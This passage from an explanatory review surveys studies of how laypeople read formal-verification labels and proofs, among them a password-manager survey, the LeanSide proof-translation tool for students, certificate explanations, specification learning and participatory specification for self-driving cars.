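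Labels can also lead people to assume that more was checked than actually was. In a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, the WebTrust seal raised people's expectations of an online shop's products, although it covered the shop's business and security practices, not the products. Similarly, a buyer who sees "formally verified" may take a proof about one property of a car as a guarantee about the whole car.

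### A verified password manager

In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion about password managers, which are programs that create and store a person's passwords.

The researchers first interviewed fifteen people from their own network, who carried out everyday tasks with a password manager. Ten used a version with a green icon next to the features that developers could formally verify, along with short explanations, and five used the ordinary version. The features had not actually been verified, and the researchers told participants that the product was unfinished.

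Of the ten people who saw the icon, six correctly said it applied to the password generator and the storage. Three thought the whole product was verified, one of them because "I saw the icon in several places". One could not say. When asked what the icon meant, five mentioned formal verification and five mentioned security in general. Participants also said they trusted a verified product more. Ten people are too few to estimate how common these mistakes are, but some participants made them even with an icon next to each feature and an explanation available.

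In the main study, 200 people recruited online read a list of factors and said whether each would make them more willing to use a password manager. The researchers avoided the term "formal verification". They described the product as mathematically correct and added that "its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof".

| Factor | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
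| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| Support materials, such as tutorials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to test whether people would agree to anything that sounded good, and 153 of the 200 respondents approved of certification by it. Only 20 more, 173 in all (86.5 per cent), approved of mathematical correctness, and most differences between pairs of factors were not statistically significant. The survey shows that people like the idea of a proof when someone suggests it to them, but much of that support may reflect a readiness to approve of anything positive.

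When giving their reasons, 67 people mentioned mathematics, and one said it "doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security, and some expected stronger passwords or fewer successful attacks. Whether a proof provides these benefits depends on which property it proves. For example, a proof that every password has the requested length does not stop a thief from opening the vault.

The survey also described failures and asked whether each would make people stop using a password manager. Of the respondents, 96 per cent said they would stop if the vault exposed their passwords, and 54.5 per cent if the generator left out the digits they had asked for. Carreira and colleagues conclude that people value the guarantees verification can provide, but people would presumably abandon a product that exposed their passwords whether or not anyone had promised them a proof. The answers are more useful for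 deciding which properties to prove first, and a similar survey of passengers and cyclists could help a carmaker do the same.

### Why the two studies disagree

People want a password manager to keep secrets, which a proof can address directly, but no proof about FinBot could guarantee that it will make money, which is what they want from a financial adviser.

The wording differed too. In the password survey, the description included a statement of how trustworthy the product was. The FinBot text included strong claims about the proof, followed by a warning about what the proof did not ensure, which made it more honest and probably less persuasive.

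The difference between the tasks may matter most. Every participant in the password survey considered mathematical correctness as a separate item on a short list and said whether it would make them more willing. In the adviser experiment, each person saw only one adviser and then named a sum of money, and nobody drew their attention to the proof. People may sincerely say that a proof matters to them and still give it little weight among the other details on a web page. The 2024 study of seals fits this explanation, because its participants rated a proof as important but did not trust the system more when they saw one.

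None of the three studies measured whether people's trust varies with what is actually guaranteed. Siu and colleagues measured understanding but not trust. The other two teams measured trust or willingness but offered only one verified version of each product, so participants could not respond differently to a strong proof and a weak one.

A better experiment would vary what the proof covers. One group of passengers would learn that the proof of a car's braking assumes a dry road, and another that it also covers wet roads. Both groups would then decide whether to ride on a dry day and on a rainy one. If passengers understand the information and act on it, the groups should differ mainly on the rainy day. If both are equally willing to ride in the rain, a manufacturer gains as much trust from the weaker proof as from the stronger one.

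### Students who work with a proof checker

One system that lets untrained people use a proof checker has been studied in detail with real users. Guo, Kothari and colleagues built the system, described in *LeanSide* (2026), for a university linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Language models translate each step into code for the proof checker, Lean, and try to prove it. Lean checks the result, and another model translates the outcome back into English, so the student can see how the system interpreted each step and whether Lean confirmed it.

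In two-hour sessions, 23 students wrote and revised proofs with this help. None knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof in it. About three in five revisions brought real progress. In just under three in ten, the student got stuck, went in a wrong direction or gained nothing.

The weak point was the translation into Lean. Experts judged that the system changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. It often fixed small mistakes without flagging them, such as a missing transpose (which swaps a matrix's rows and columns), because the faulty version would not compile. Lean then confirmed a statement the student had not written. Students matched the experts' judgement on 83 per cent of these altered steps, and some discovered their own mistakes by noticing the difference. In three cases they overlooked the change, and none of those revisions was productive.

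Doubtful students became more confident when they compared each translated step with what they had meant. A mark showing that the whole proof was verified did not immediately have this effect. Comparing the steps is a sensible way to use a proof checker, because it can catch a valid proof of the wrong statement.

After a five-minute introduction, 20 of the 23 students said that reading the Lean code gave them no information they needed, although they found it useful to know that the code existed. The other three learned something from its comments. One discovered that Lean had confirmed a step trivially, because both sides of the equation reduced to zero.

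Unlike a passenger reading a carmaker's theorem, these students were studying the subject and had a statement of their own in mind to compare with the translation. Every student also used LeanSide, so the study does not show whether they would have done as well with an ordinary chatbot.

### Explanations that still need readers

Other tools try to turn verification results into a form that more people can read. Their developers have tested whether the output is accurate, but have done little to test whether it helps readers.

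*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) deals with proof certificates for bank procedures, such as checking a customer against a sanctions list. One small neural network writes an English explanation of a certificate. A second network sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the certificate, and an ordinary program compares the result with the original. If the explanation mentions a step that is not in the certificate, the rebuilt version should contain that step too, which would make the comparison fail.

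Of 420 explanations, 90.0 per cent passed this check, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best pair of general language models the researchers tried. The comparison favoured their system, which could choose among 37 settings, while the language models had one attempt each. With any single setting, their system passed at most 61.7 per cent of the time. The check looks for wrong facts rather than missing ones, so an explanation can pass while leaving out something the reader needed. Staff at the bank found the explanations understandable, but the researchers leave a formal test with readers to future work.

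Failed proofs also need explaining. A counterexample can contain thousands or even millions of true-or-false values, most of them irrelevant to the fault. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, describes a method that picks out the relevant values and states them in the terms of the application. Suppose a railway signal may show green only if its route is reserved, its points are set correctly and no train is on the route. If the signal is green and a train is on the route, but the other conditions hold, the method reports the train. When several facts could explain the failure, it uses a ranking of how interesting each type of fact is. Eriksson demonstrates the method on examples and intends it for engineers, though an accident investigator could use the same kind of explanation.

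Developers also need help writing the right formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that shows users what a formula means and gives examples, so that they can compare these with what they intended and revise the formula. Its creators found it helpful when they turned dangerous driving situations from an international standard into formulas, but they are logicians judging their own tool, so this is weak evidence that it would help anyone else. Siu and colleagues still recommend research on showing examples alongside rules.

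#### Questions instead of formulas

People may not need to write a formula themselves. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), a program works out the formula from a person's judgements. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. The program shows the user short sequences of events, such as "pick up, pick up, deliver", and the user accepts or rejects each one. The program keeps a list of all formulas consistent with the answers so far. It chooses each new sequence to satisfy one formula on the list and violate another, so every answer eliminates at least one formula.

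With the most thorough settings, the program found the right formula for all 36 test targets. After ten initial examples, it needed on average fewer than seven further answers, but these came from a simulated user. A real person will sometimes make a mistake, and a single wrong answer would permanently remove the correct formula from the list. The program would need some way to notice contradictions and ask again. Even so, judging one sequence should be easier than judging every plan a rule allows, the task people failed at in the capture-the-flag experiment.

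Other tools let users put their own questions to a solver. IAM Access Analyzer, offered by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers ask whether outsiders can read their data, without needing to know any logic. Customers write rules for who may read the data, and the rules can combine in unexpected ways. Suppose one rule admits employees, and another admits every request that does not come from a competitor's network. The customer meant the second rule to keep the competitor out, but it lets in everyone else. The tool translates the rules into formulas, checks whether outsiders can get in, and reports what it finds.

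This works well because access rules already consist of symbols, so the model matches them very closely. A carmaker could offer a similar tool for braking, but its answers would depend on physical assumptions. A fleet operator might ask whether a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop for an obstacle 60 metres away. With the braking figures used earlier, the car can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one. An answer that left out the state of the road would be worse than none, so the tool would have to prompt for it or report both results.

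### Involving people in the specification

Better explanations cannot help someone whose concern the developer never wrote down. Salehi Fathabadi proposes participatory verification, in which the people affected would first discuss their values in workshops, and specialists would turn these values into formulas. The participants would then review the formulas, presented as notation, plain language, diagrams and scenarios, and negotiate over conflicts. After the proof, they would learn what it covers and which assumptions it depends on.

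One of the example formulas states that whenever a pedestrian is present at an intersection, pedestrian safety takes priority over traffic efficiency. Many people would agree with this, but it doesn't settle what a car should do in difficult cases. Suppose a car has to cross a market square full of people. If it waits for a completely clear path, it may never cross. If it creeps forward, people will probably make room, at some small risk to them. People who favor waiting and people who favor creeping could both claim that the formula supports them until someone specifies how slowly the car must creep and how close it may come to a person.

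Salehi Fathabadi also wants to verify how trust changes, for example that it eventually adapts appropriately whenever new evidence arrives. When one machine relies on another's signals, engineers could program such a rule and prove that the machine follows it. To verify how people's trust changes, engineers would need a reliable model of human trust. The adviser experiment shows how hard that would be, since people changed their opinion sharply in response to a result that depended partly on the market.

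This untested proposal depends on laypeople being able to review specifications, and the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that many of them would approve a faulty one, even if it were written in plain English. Scenarios may work better than text, but that would need testing. A few dozen people in a workshop also cannot speak for millions of road users. Salehi Fathabadi acknowledges this problem and is exploring representative sampling, which raises its own questions of fairness.

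*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) sets out related research problems after a workshop of British specialists in computing, robotics, psychology and sociology. It uses the UK Highway Code for examples of rules that rely on a reader's judgement. Drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can, but not "cut in". Drivers should also not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, a rule a car can obey only if it can predict what the other driver will do. The paper covers requirements in general and deliberately leaves their translation into formulas for later.

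The overtaking rule shows where laypeople could contribute. An engineer has to replace "cut in" with a number that logic does not determine, such as a minimum gap in metres. Cyclists could watch clips of cars pulling in at different distances in front of a bicycle and mark the ones they find unacceptable. A program like Roy and Huang's could then propose a rule that fits their answers, and a second group could check it against new clips. People would judge situations they know from the road, and specialists would remain responsible for the formula. Nobody knows yet how well this would work, but researchers could test it with the clips and a few dozen cyclists, without a self-driving car.
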